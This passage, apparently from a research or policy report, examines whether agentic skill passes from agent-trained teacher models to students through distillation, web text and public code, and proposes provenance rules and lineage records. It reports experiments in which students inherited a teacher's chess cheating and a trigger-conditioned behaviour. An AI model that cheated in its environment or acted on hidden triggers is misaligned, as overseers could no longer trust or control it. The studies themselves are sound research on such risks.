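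The 17.5-point difference is the equivalent of leakage for counting, and it passed through ordinary text alone. When Dubiński and colleagues restricted LoRA to the attention layers in both models, the student reached 59.8%. A steering vector trained directly on the counting task reached 48.8% and failed completely on counts above the training range, where the attention-only student still got 11.1% right. That student had therefore gained something broader than a single vector could supply.

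The second skill was one that the student lacked entirely. The researchers built a small neural network with random weights and trained a teacher to predict its four outputs from four inputs, which took 50,000 examples. The teacher then wrote text with no digits and no words related to the task. A student trained on that text learned the answer format but not the skill. All of its answers were four whole numbers separated by commas, compared with 0.1% of the original model's answers, but they explained none of the variation in the network's outputs.

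Some of the skill did pass when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, instead of only the tokens the teacher wrote. That student explained 38% of the variation, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. A reasoning model that already has some agentic skill is probably closer to the counting case than to this one, because training can strengthen a skill the model already has. Agentic skill is also far more complicated than counting letters, and nobody knows how that would affect transfer.

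Dubiński and colleagues found larger effects for an agent's tendencies. They made a teacher cheat in a chess environment, then trained students on number lists the teacher had written, again using the teacher's probabilities. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In another test, a teacher answered in French only when the prompt contained a female name. Its students answered in French on 23.5% of those prompts and never on the others.

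That last result matters for testing because an inherited tendency to act might appear only when the student has tools. Dang and colleagues tried to pass on a deletion habit that depended on a trigger phrase, but their students inherited none of it, so such habits don't always transfer.

The skill results hold only when teacher and student share a base model. Dubiński and colleagues trained Nemotron, a model from another family, on the Qwen counting teacher's answers and found no measurable effect. Nemotron scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. It could learn the task, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%.

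### A student that starts from scratch

Lee and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. Unlearning trains a model to stop showing an ability, but the ability often remains in the weights, and a little more training can bring it back. When Lee and colleagues trained freshly initialised students on the outputs of unlearned models, the students learned the behaviour in those outputs but did not acquire the hidden ability.

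This is compatible with the counting experiment, because Lee and colleagues' students did not start from their teachers' weights. But nothing keeps an agent-trained teacher's skill out of its traces, and a student can imitate any habits the traces show, regardless of its starting weights. The experiment is good evidence that skills absent from the text don't transfer, but it doesn't show that agentic skill is absent from a teacher's maths solutions.

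### What a shared base model changes

For preferences, the barrier between base models is not complete. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of small students on biased lists of numbers and counted those whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student. The third column gives the median increase among the students counted:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase, in points |
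|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, two architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

These counts are far above chance, so transfer does not require shared starting weights, though they make it much stronger in this setting. The largest increases between different Pythia models also tended to come after very long training, which made the students worse at language.

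The barrier between different models was lower in on-policy distillation, where a preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In the main comparison, students that were the same model as their teacher had no consistent advantage. Much of this transfer may not have been strictly subliminal, because the teacher's probabilities included bears even though the text did not mention them. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the probabilities that the student had to match, almost nothing passed from Pythia-160M to a larger Pythia model. An agent-trained teacher could similarly give high probabilities to words such as "run" and "check" in a maths solution that does not contain them.

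Developer A pretrained its model from scratch and took only written traces from the teacher model. Current evidence gives little reason to expect agentic skill to reach A's model subliminally, although a small shift in propensity remains possible. The larger risk comes from what the traces visibly contain and how A's grader scores answers.

The risk of subliminal skill transfer is higher for a developer that starts from an open-weight base model and takes its traces from an agent-trained model built on the same base, because all the successful tests used that combination. The developer could lower the risk by choosing a teacher with an unrelated base and training only on the teacher's written text. It would need to know where both sets of weights came from to confirm that the bases are unrelated, because Tang and colleagues found noticeable transfer even between models that shared starting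 weights but were trained on data in a different order.

The missing experiment on reasoning traces could test this with two groups of students, one built on the teachers' base model and one on an unrelated base. Both groups would train on the same traces from the agent-trained and agent-free teachers. Computing leakage within each group would reduce the effect of differences in general ability between the two bases. If only the first group showed leakage, the skill would probably be passing subliminally, and editing the traces would do little to stop it. Similar leakage in both groups would suggest that the text itself carries the skill.

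## Web text, public datasets and base models of unclear origin

Premise 3 of the case against the exclusion is that developers cannot easily avoid the outputs of agent-trained teachers. Developer A could have chosen a different teacher and grader, but it has much less control over what a web crawl contains or what its teacher was trained on.

### How much of the web do models write?

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for pretraining. The snapshots go back to January 2019.

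A detector of AI text misses some pages and wrongly flags others, so the share it flags is

share flagged = p × s + (1 − p) × e,

where p is the true share of AI pages, s is the fraction of those that the detector catches, and e is the fraction of human pages that it flags by mistake. Visokay and colleagues estimated e largely from pages crawled before 2022, when hardly any AI text existed, and s from texts of known origin. They then worked back to p, with a 95% range of 22.9% to 24.4%.

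Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) reached a much lower figure in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study from August. They ran one of the same detectors on 10,000 English pages from the July 2026 crawl and flagged 10% of them, without correcting for errors. The detector had flagged about 1% of pages in 2021, so e is about 1%. For the two studies to agree, s would have to be about 39%, which means the detector would miss about three in five AI pages. The restriction to English makes the gap harder to explain, because Visokay and colleagues find more AI text on English pages than on others. They also leave out pages with under 500 characters of text, which may explain part of the gap. The gap is far wider than their 95% range, and A would be wise to plan for an AI share anywhere from a tenth to a quarter.

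Newer pages show more signs of AI writing. Of the July pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 35% showed such signs. The Pew Research Center, which published the study, warns that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date and that these are not a random sample. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the company Graphite ran three detectors on 55,400 English articles and found that about half of the new ones were written mainly by AI, a share that has barely changed since early 2025.

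None of these detectors can determine whether the model behind a page had agent training, but the dates give a rough idea. Visokay and colleagues estimate the growth since January 2025 at 8.1 percentage points a year, so about 13 of the 24 points have appeared since then. Coding agents came into wide use in the same period, and many of the models that generated the newer pages probably had some agent training.

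A model can learn little about acting from most of these pages, though. AI text is most common on the least connected sites, at 27.5% of pages. These sites include a Louisville dog-walking service and a French roofing contractor. A model trained on a chatbot's description of a roofing business may pick up some of the chatbot's style, but the description doesn't show anyone carrying out a task. The figure is 11.6% on the most central sites, and Bestvater and colleagues flagged only about 1% of pages on .edu and .gov domains. A developer could reduce its exposure to AI text by favouring such sites, but would lose much of the web.

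### Public code

Code is more likely to carry agentic skill, because an agent usually writes it in the middle of a task. Many agents also leave a mark on the code they help write. A commit, which is a saved set of changes to a project, may list the agent as author or co-author, or include a line that names the tool. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) searched for such marks in 5,682 GitHub repositories, which hold the packages that other software depends on most. The share of commits with a mark rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Nearly all the growth came from lines that declare an AI's assistance. Commits with an agent as their author made up about 0.4% of all commits at both the start and the end of the year, so people may have done much of the work in the other marked commits.

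Counts of marks miss every agent that leaves none. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories in several ways. Searching for commits under the account of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, they found 28,154. When they added signatures in commit messages, the total rose to 850,157, about thirty times as many, and they call even this a lower bound. The true share is certainly higher than the 5.32%, but it would be wrong to multiply that figure by thirty, because the count behind it already included several kinds of mark.

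Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, counted projects instead of commits and estimated that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had used a coding agent by February 2026. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) put the share at 15% to 19% in October 2025. These figures are much higher than the share of commits because a project counts if it has even one signed commit or one settings file.

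Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) gives a later figure. In late November, 17.8% of 1,990 recent pull requests (proposals to change a project) carried an agent's mark. The report's figures need some caution because Amplifying updates them automatically and doesn't always rewrite the text around them. For example, it describes Google's agent Jules as a quiet riser in a week when Jules opened only nine pull requests.

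Another approach is to examine the code itself. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) trained a classifier on Python functions from 2018, which people must have written, and on functions that language models wrote for comparison. Such a classifier can detect unsigned AI-written code, but it can't distinguish an agent's work from an answer that a programmer copied from a chatbot.

A's model could learn more from pull requests than from commits. A commit shows only the finished change, while a pull request, as Robbes and colleagues point out, records the whole development, including automated checks and reviewers' comments. If an agent proposes a fix, a test fails, and the agent changes its approach, the pull request contains a choice that follows an observation, as an agent run does. A crawl that includes public pull requests probably breaks A's third ban.

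Projects also contain instruction files for agents. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* found 1,091 such files in 353 of its repositories. Many list build commands and house style, but some explain how to approach a problem. Robbes and colleagues link to a 188-line plan that divides one feature into phases and steps, with follow-up tests and a list of risks. Agents sometimes write these files themselves.

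These studies count marks and projects, not agent runs in a web crawl, and none measures what a model learns from such runs. The closest evidence is Yandex's experiment, in which adding tool-use runs to pretraining made a model easier to turn into an agent. But Yandex added those runs deliberately, and presumably in a much higher concentration than an ordinary crawl would contain.

### What DeepSeek noticed in its own crawl

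DeepSeek has described this kind of contamination in its own data. In the supplement to the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it says it trained the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not add synthetic data. But it noticed that some pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", and it accepts that the base model may have acquired knowledge from other powerful models this way. It says it did not intentionally include OpenAI's output in the cooldown, the last phase of pretraining.

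This is good evidence that a developer can take in another laboratory's outputs without choosing to, but weaker evidence about agentic skill. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, when about 11% of pages contained AI text, according to Visokay and colleagues' figures. Most of the models that wrote this text probably had much less agent training than 2026 models. A's recent crawl would contain about twice as much AI text, from models that are more often agents.

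### Following a dataset back

Suppose A downloads a public set of reasoning traces instead of collecting its own, and the documentation lists DeepSeek-R1 as their source. A then knows the teacher, but R1 was itself trained with help from DeepSeek-V3, the company's general chat model. V3 compared pairs of answers, four times for each pair. DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear verdict and used them to train the reward model that scored R1's helpfulness. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, R1 was also trained on the non-reasoning part of V3's fine-tuning data. Both models were built on V3-Base, whose training data includes an unknown number of OpenAI answers.

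So a dataset with one name on it derives from at least four models at two companies. A can trace this only because DeepSeek published an unusually detailed paper. A still can't find out whether V3's fine-tuning data included any tool use, which matters most for the exclusion.

A skill's origin is even harder to trace when the teacher model is closed. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report, describes a dataset that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University assembled in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. The researchers' paper names the models that wrote the text, but OpenAI has not published o1's training data, so readers can't tell whether o1 had been trained to use tools.

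### Starting from someone else's weights

A developer inherits more by fine-tuning an existing model than by borrowing text. The new model starts with all of the base model's weights, and so with anything the base learned from agent runs. Fine-tuning usually changes those weights only slightly. Later training on maths might hide some of the agentic skill, but Lee and colleagues' work on unlearning suggests that a little more training could bring it back.

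The exclusion therefore has to cover the base model as well as the developer's own training runs. Thomson Reuters named Qwen as the base of its Thomson-1.0 models, so a customer at least knows which model to investigate next.

However, knowing which base model R1 was built on doesn't reveal what that model was trained on. The *DeepSeek R1* entry in the OSAI Index, which assesses the openness of AI models, links to the weights of V3-Base but finds its pretraining data undocumented, apart from the claim that it amounts to 14.8 trillion tokens in Chinese and English. The entry also finds R1's post-training data undocumented.

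Outsiders sometimes learn only by chance which teacher model was used to train another. Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) describes a Chinese military unit that had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries to run inside military networks. The use of GPT-3.5 is public because the researchers wrote a paper about it.

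### Who is said to train on whom

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in violation of its terms:

| Company | Alleged exchanges | What Anthropic says the company was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against rubrics, censorship-safe answers to political questions |
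| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning and tool use, coding and data analysis, computer-use agents, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use and orchestration |

If these figures are right, about 99% of the exchanges went to the two companies that Anthropic says wanted agentic skill, though some of those exchanges may not have been about agents. DeepSeek had the fewest exchanges, but its case is the most similar to Developer A's. Anthropic claims that DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model for reinforcement learning, which is how Developer A used its second open-weight model.

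These remain allegations. Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, says it identified each one with high confidence from request metadata and other technical evidence, but it has published a summary rather than the exchanges.

The dispute grew in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Hamit (2026) reports in *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. Moonshot denied this and credited its own innovations, according to Military Times. Business Today's *US claims China's Moonshot AI used Anthropic's Fable 5* quotes the Chinese embassy as calling the claims "entirely unfounded".

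Outside experts were also doubtful. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence, and Hamit reports that some thought Fable too recent to have been K3's main source. But The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. K3 could have learned the name because Moonshot trained it on Claude's output, or from web pages that contain Claude's answers, so the rate is weak evidence of distillation without the same count for other models trained on similar crawls.

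Researchers' own papers are firmer evidence, because the people who trained a model name its teacher. The Reuters review of November 2026 covers more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. Besides the o1 dataset, it cites a 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems, then used the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such work. This is a documented attempt to pass on an agentic skill through a teacher's text. But the papers describe research projects and don't show how much American models contributed to the companies' main models.

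People close to the matter disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In talks with US officials in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. Anthropic also calls it widely used and legitimate, but objects to competitors using it covertly. China says that American companies do much the same, although Military Times gives no examples. Open use of another company's model is not confined to China. The talkie team, for example, chose Claude as a judge.

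Whether the allegations are true makes little difference to A's choice of a current teacher, because DeepSeek now trains agents itself. DeepSeek-V4 would be an agent-trained teacher even if the company had never queried Claude. The allegations matter more for an older model that seems to have had no agent training. If its makers used Claude, the model could have an agent-trained ancestor that its paper doesn't mention.

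### Why the terms of service favour open weights

The Straits Times notes that OpenAI restricts the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and that Anthropic does not allow such use without permission. A's model for scientific questions might well count as a competitor. If A wants to respect these terms, it will probably use open-weight models as teachers, because it can run them on its own machines and their licences often permit training other models on their output.

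Under the terms, A loses the chance to learn from a model whose maker knows its full history and could choose to certify how it trained the model. With an open-weight teacher, A may be several steps away from anyone who knows that history. If the teacher's makers used a closed model in breach of its terms, A will still receive some of that model's influence indirectly. The terms don't deprive A of a teacher that isn't an agent, since the leading closed models are agents too.

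### Are there any agent-free teachers left?

Under a strict definition, an agent-free teacher has no agent training anywhere in its lineage. That probably rules out every model pretrained on a recent, unfiltered web crawl. A more practical definition would allow stray web pages and rule out only teachers whose makers trained them to act, or trained them on the outputs of a model that somebody else had trained to act.

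DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1, is a good candidate. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base, with no worked examples to imitate. At each of 10,400 steps, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 problems, about 5.3 million in all. Fixed rules scored its answers to maths, coding and logic problems. For coding problems, a program ran the model's code against tests, but only to produce the score. The paper describes no stage in which the model read the test results and tried again. On AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, the model's success rate rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when DeepSeek combined several answers to each problem.

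R1-Zero's working is hard to read and sometimes switches between English and Chinese. A could have another model tidy it up, but would then have to check that model's history too. R1 writes more clearly, and *DeepSeek-R1* describes no agent training for it either, though its training used V3's judgements and fine-tuning data. The OSAI Index also lists a later release, R1-0528, so A would need to record which version produced its traces.

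The claim that R1 is agent-free rests mostly on DeepSeek's word. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the company told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. The referees' questions give this denial some weight, but DeepSeek did not publish the training data with the paper, and the denial covers only OpenAI's models and only reasoning examples. Stanford CRFM gives DeepSeek no points for disclosing how it acquires data or which public datasets it uses, but gives it credit for its disclosures about synthetic data. Anthropic's post doesn't date DeepSeek's alleged exchanges, so it neither supports nor undermines the claim about R1. Moonshot's claim that K3 is its own work is even harder to check. Outsiders can test a model whose weights are published, but the weights don't list its training data.

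Researchers who distil reasoning in 2026 often choose newer teachers than R1, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which suggests that they expect better results from them. Measuring how much reasoning quality A would lose by using R1 would require training identical students on traces from each teacher. For problems with checkable answers, A can make up for a weaker teacher by sampling more solutions and keeping the correct ones. If R1 solves a problem 5% of the time, 59 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success, while a problem it solves 0.1% of the time needs about 3,000 attempts for the same chance. A would therefore lose quality mainly on the hardest problems and on open-ended questions where no program can pick out the good answers.

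A could also repeat the R1-Zero procedure on its own base model, without a teacher. It would then use no borrowed traces, and it would need no borrowed grader as long as it kept to problems that a program can check. The result might be worse than DeepSeek's if A's base model is weaker, and A would have to give up the open-ended scientific questions it wanted a grader for.

Premise 3 is therefore too strong for teachers and graders, because A can avoid them if it accepts an older teacher or does more work itself. The premise holds much better for pretraining, because even a developer with no teacher needs a large body of text, and a recent crawl includes some work by agents.

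## Provenance rules for teacher models and synthetic data

A developer who wants to avoid agent-trained teachers needs a rule about which models and datasets it may use, and records good enough to apply it. The rule has to cover where training data came from as well as what it contains, because a teacher's habits can pass to a student even after the data is filtered. Dang and colleagues discarded every plan that mentioned deletion, and the student still picked up the teacher's habit.

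### Drawing the lineage

A lineage graph is a diagram of everything that went into a model. Its nodes are models and datasets. A plain arrow connects each dataset to any model that trained on it. An arrow that starts at a model carries one of five labels, depending on what the model contributed:

| Label | Example | Repair if the model breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote | A's teacher solved maths problems | Drop the text and get it from another source |
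| Graded | A's second open-weight model scored answers | Discard the scores and grade again |
| Rewrote | A model rephrased web pages | Go back to the original pages |
| Filtered | A model chose which pages to keep | Filter the raw crawl again |
| Initialised | Qwen supplied the starting weights of Thomson-1.0 | Start again from other weights |

In every case the developer must also repeat the training that used the faulty item, which costs little for a final round of fine-tuning but is prohibitively expensive for pretraining.

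Developer A's own part of the graph is small, with a web crawl, a set of reasoning traces, a set of graded answers and the two open-weight models that helped make them. But each of those models has its own graph. If one of them were DeepSeek-V4, more than ten specialist teachers would be linked directly to it. The arrows from those teachers would be labeled "graded", because the student writes the text in on-policy distillation, but the graph should note that the teachers scored every token.

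### How far back must a rule reach?

The simplest provenance rule covers only the immediate teacher, so it misses agentic skill inherited from earlier teachers. For example, a small company might fine-tune a reasoning model, Model B, on maths solutions from a leading agent. If the company never connects B to an environment or trains it on recorded agent runs, it can truthfully state that B had no agent training. Developer A then trains its own model on B's solutions. If the agent's solutions gave B 7 points of leakage, and half of any leakage survived each further step (both figures are invented), A's model would still have 3.5 points. A developer could also get around the rule deliberately by placing a model like B between its own model and the teacher it wanted to use.

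Extending the rule to all ancestors stops this, but it may leave almost nothing to use. DeepSeek-R1's graph contains at least four models. If stray web pages count as ancestry, every model pretrained on a recent crawl fails. Even if they don't, each additional ancestor makes a model less likely to pass. If each of ten ancestors independently has a 90% chance of being free of agent training, the chance that all ten are is 35%. At 80% each, it is 11%.

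The rule also has to cover ancestor models with no provenance record. Treating them as failures is harsh, because a maker that publishes its own model's history in detail can still fail the rule if one of its suppliers published nothing. But letting them pass would reward makers for keeping no records and make the rule easy to satisfy by disclosing nothing.

### Four grades of strictness

The runs rule is the mildest and forbids only recorded agent runs, as A's third ban does. Luo and colleagues' definition of a run is too narrow for a ban because it requires a record of every change in the environment, which most published transcripts leave out. A could instead forbid any text in which a model takes an action in response to an earlier result. The rule closes the most direct route and has little downside beyond the work of searching the data. It still allows reasoning traces, grades and starting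 weights from agent-trained models.

The teacher rule also bars any model with agent training from being a direct source for the student, whichever of the five labels its arrow carries. This keeps out an agent-trained grader's preferences and the visible habits in an agent's solutions, but still allows models like B. It also excludes most of the strongest current teachers.

Under the ancestry rule, no synthetic data may have an agent-trained model anywhere in its lineage. A model like B fails this rule. But the rule can apply only to identified synthetic data, so it does not cover unlabelled AI text in the web crawl. The main drawbacks are that few teachers qualify and that tracing their ancestry takes work.

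The cut-off rule keeps all this and accepts only pretraining text from before a fixed date, both for A's model and for every model in the lineage of its synthetic data. A sensible date is the start of 2021, as in the missing experiment on reasoning traces. A should take the text from web archives saved before then, which are more reliable than the dates printed on pages, because a copy saved in 2020 can't contain a paragraph added in 2023. The model can still learn some skill under this rule, but it is mostly the ordinary skill that any model can learn from human writing, which isn't leakage. The model also knows nothing that happened after 2020, which is a serious loss for a science model, though users could make up some of it by pasting recent papers into their questions.

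A developer can also apply a different grade to each label. For example, it could apply the ancestry rule to starting weights, which carry the most agentic skill, and ask nothing about models that only filtered its web pages.

### Auditing Developer A

Suppose A pretrained on 8 trillion tokens, made up of 7 trillion from web pages and 1 trillion from public code and pull requests. Its 500,000 reasoning traces average 5,000 tokens, or 2.5 billion in all. During reinforcement learning its model wrote 500,000 answers of 4,000 tokens each, another 2 billion, and the second open-weight model graded them. A search finds 20 billion tokens of agent runs among the pull requests, and 2.7 trillion tokens of the pretraining text also appear in archives from before 2021. All these sizes are invented. The table shows how many tokens survive, in billions:

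| Rule | Pretraining text | Reasoning traces | Answers with usable grades | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 2.5 | 2 | 8,004.5 |
| Runs rule | 7,980 | 2.5 | 2 | 7,984.5 |
| Teacher rule | 7,980 | 0 | 0 | 7,980 |
| Ancestry rule | 7,980 | 0 | 0 | 7,980 |
| Cut-off rule | 2,700 | 0 | 0 | 2,700 |

Moving from the runs rule to the teacher rule removes about 0.06% of A's data, measured in tokens. But those tokens are all the data A used to turn a text predictor into a reasoning model, so the percentage is a poor guide to how much a rule affects the result.

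The teacher rule and the ancestry rule remove the same tokens here because both of A's helpers had agent training. Only the teacher rule would let A replace them with 500,000 new solutions written by Model B. Under the ancestry rule, R1 is also doubtful as a source because it shares undocumented fine-tuning data with DeepSeek-V3. R1-Zero would pass, as long as stray web pages in its base model's crawl don't count.

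R1-Zero fails the cut-off rule because that crawl contained answers from OpenAI's models. A would have to repeat R1-Zero's training on its own base model and use the resulting model to generate the traces. A could recover the 2.5 billion tokens this way, but it would need people to grade the open-ended answers.

The choice of filter could change these results. If A had selected its web pages with an agent-trained model, a teacher rule read literally would disqualify all 7 trillion tokens of web text, even though that model wrote none of them. A could fix this by running a different filter over the raw crawl, if it had kept it.

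### What the record has to contain

A can apply these rules only if someone wrote down how each dataset came about. A usable record for its reasoning traces might look like this:

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Generating model and version | Name, release date and a digital fingerprint of the weight files |
| Role of the model | Wrote the solutions; people wrote the problems |
| Prompts | Full text, including the system prompt and any attached notes |
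| Tools enabled | None |
| Filters | Kept solutions with the right final answer; 310,000 removed, listed by type of problem |
| Date | March 2026 |
| Developer's statement on agent training | "Yes, by reinforcement learning in coding environments" |

Some of these fields record information that a reader of the traces would miss. The prompts matter because a model can use an agent's knowledge without having learned it. For example, a teacher with no agent training might write solutions shaped by an agent's stored notes if it reads them before each problem.

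The record should also include how much each filter removed. In the experiment by Dang and colleagues, an auditor could have told from the removal rate alone that the deleting teacher was unusual, even though the surviving plans looked harmless.

The last field needs the most careful wording. It should ask the teacher's developer whether this version, or any model that supplied its weights, text or scores, was trained at any stage on multi-step action in an environment, either by reinforcement learning or on recorded runs. This is better than A asking whether the model "is an agent", because that answer may depend on how the developer markets it. The question covers every stage because DeepSeek added agentic data in mid-training, before the stages that people usually call post-training. The possible answers should be "yes", "no" and "unknown", and a developer who answers "no" should list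 the models it checked.

### Who could vouch for a closed teacher?

A model's weights don't reveal its history, even when outsiders can inspect them, so for both open and closed teachers, someone with access to the training records has to answer the question. The model's maker is the obvious choice, but it has a reason to shade the answer, particularly if "no" wins customers. Its statement would be more reliable in a contract that made it liable for a false answer.

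An independent auditor could check the statement under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the result. This would give away few trade secrets, since "no agent training in this lineage" doesn't reveal how the company curates its data. Large-scale agent training needs a platform for running environments, like DeepSeek's, and the auditor could check the platform's logs to see which models trained there. Training a model to imitate recorded runs leaves fewer such traces, so the auditor would have to search the training data itself.

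A regulator could do the same with legal force. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission can order a provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents, and providers that give incorrect or misleading information risk a fine. The Commission can use this power only to check compliance with duties already in the AI Act, and its requirements for public summaries don't include a statement about agent training for other developers to use.

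### The European template

European law comes closest to requiring a lineage graph. Since August 2025, anyone who places a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market has had to publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is open. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

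The part on synthetic data covers training directly on another model's outputs, including distillation and AI feedback in reinforcement learning. Providers must name each general-purpose model they used that is on the market and link to its summary where one exists. For other models, including their own unreleased ones, they must give some information. A separate field, "model dependencies", covers starting weights. A provider that used one model on the market as a teacher and another as a grader would have to name both. If the makers of those two models had also named the models they used, a reader could follow the links between summaries and trace much of the graph of which models helped train which.

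The chain has gaps, though. The European Commission excludes the use of AI to clean or enrich data, so models that only filtered pages don't appear, and some that rewrote text may not either. Publicly available synthetic datasets belong in another part of the form, where providers must name only "large" ones, those that exceed 3% of all the public data of that type they used. If A had taken its 8 trillion tokens from a public archive and downloaded its reasoning traces ready-made, the threshold would be about 240 billion tokens. The traces would make up only 0.03% of the total, so A could describe them in general terms without naming the dataset or its author.

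The form also has no question about agent training. A model trained by reinforcement learning in a terminal learns from its own actions, which are not another model's output and don't clearly fit any other heading. A provider could complete every field honestly and leave readers unable to tell whether its model was an agent. The omission isn't an oversight, because the Commission designed the summary mainly to help copyright holders and other people with legal rights in the data. The Commission mentions distillation as a reason for transparency, but in connection with fair competition.

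The form is too coarse for the cut-off rule. Providers report the amount of text in three bands, and the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. A's original 8 trillion tokens and the 2.7 trillion that remain under the strictest rule both fall in that band.

### What providers have published so far

Early public summaries of training content varied in how well they covered synthetic data. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) scored the five documents they could find in January 2026 against 242 criteria. The Swiss model Apertus got full marks for transparency on synthetic and other data. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 got 60%, because its summary lacked the field for generating models available on the market and put that information in the field for unavailable models. A document for Microsoft's Phi-4 got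 9%, though Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure whether Microsoft meant it as a summary. The scores measure how well providers completed the form, and nobody checked the answers against the training data.

By August there were many more documents. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports mostly C grades for transparency and unclear wording about synthetic data. Most providers say they used Common Crawl but don't specify the snapshot, so an outsider can't check a cut-off date. Google describes whole families of models in a single document. The lab found a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax, and none from DeepSeek or Alibaba, whose models developers like A often use as teachers. A could probably follow the links from its own summary for only one step.

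Mondaq reports that later in August the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary and had not taken part in informal talks with it. More summaries may therefore appear, but the form will still not include the question that A needs answered.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the model "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". This rules out an arrow labelled "initialised" from an older model, but an older model could still have supplied text or grades, which belong under synthetic data. The document also applies to all later releases of GPT-6 Astra, so a record that cites it would still need to give the exact version.

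### California's AB 2013

California's law on training data, AB 2013, has applied since January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets covering twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). One topic is synthetic data, but a developer has to disclose only whether it used synthetic data generation, not which model generated the data. A could comply without naming either of its open-weight models. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the first disclosures, from OpenAI and Anthropic, were broad descriptions with no detail about particular datasets.

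According to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to overturn the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and compels speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the judge found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not decide whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed, and in July California's attorney general told the appeals court that the disclosures are ordinary commercial speech that helps consumers choose between products, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). CAIDP expected a decision later in the year.

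A US law requiring developers to name every teacher model would reveal much more than AB 2013 does, so it would be hard to defend if xAI wins on trade secrets. Even if xAI loses, such a law would face the objection that few consumers choose a chatbot based on which models taught it.

### Machine-readable records

A lineage graph with hundreds of nodes is too large to check by reading documents, so the records should be in a form that a program can follow. Software companies already exchange machine-readable lists of a product's components, called bills of materials. Two common formats for these, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover AI. SPDX 3.0, released in 2024, can describe models and datasets and link them with a relationship called "trainedOn". The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, has published standards for recording a dataset's source, history and permitted uses.

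These formats could hold most of the graph, but SPDX 3.0 has no standard relationship for a model that graded another model's answers, and the developer's statement on agent training would have to go into a free-text field. A group of developers could agree on extra labels fairly easily. Getting the makers of teacher models to fill them in is harder, since the formats are voluntary.

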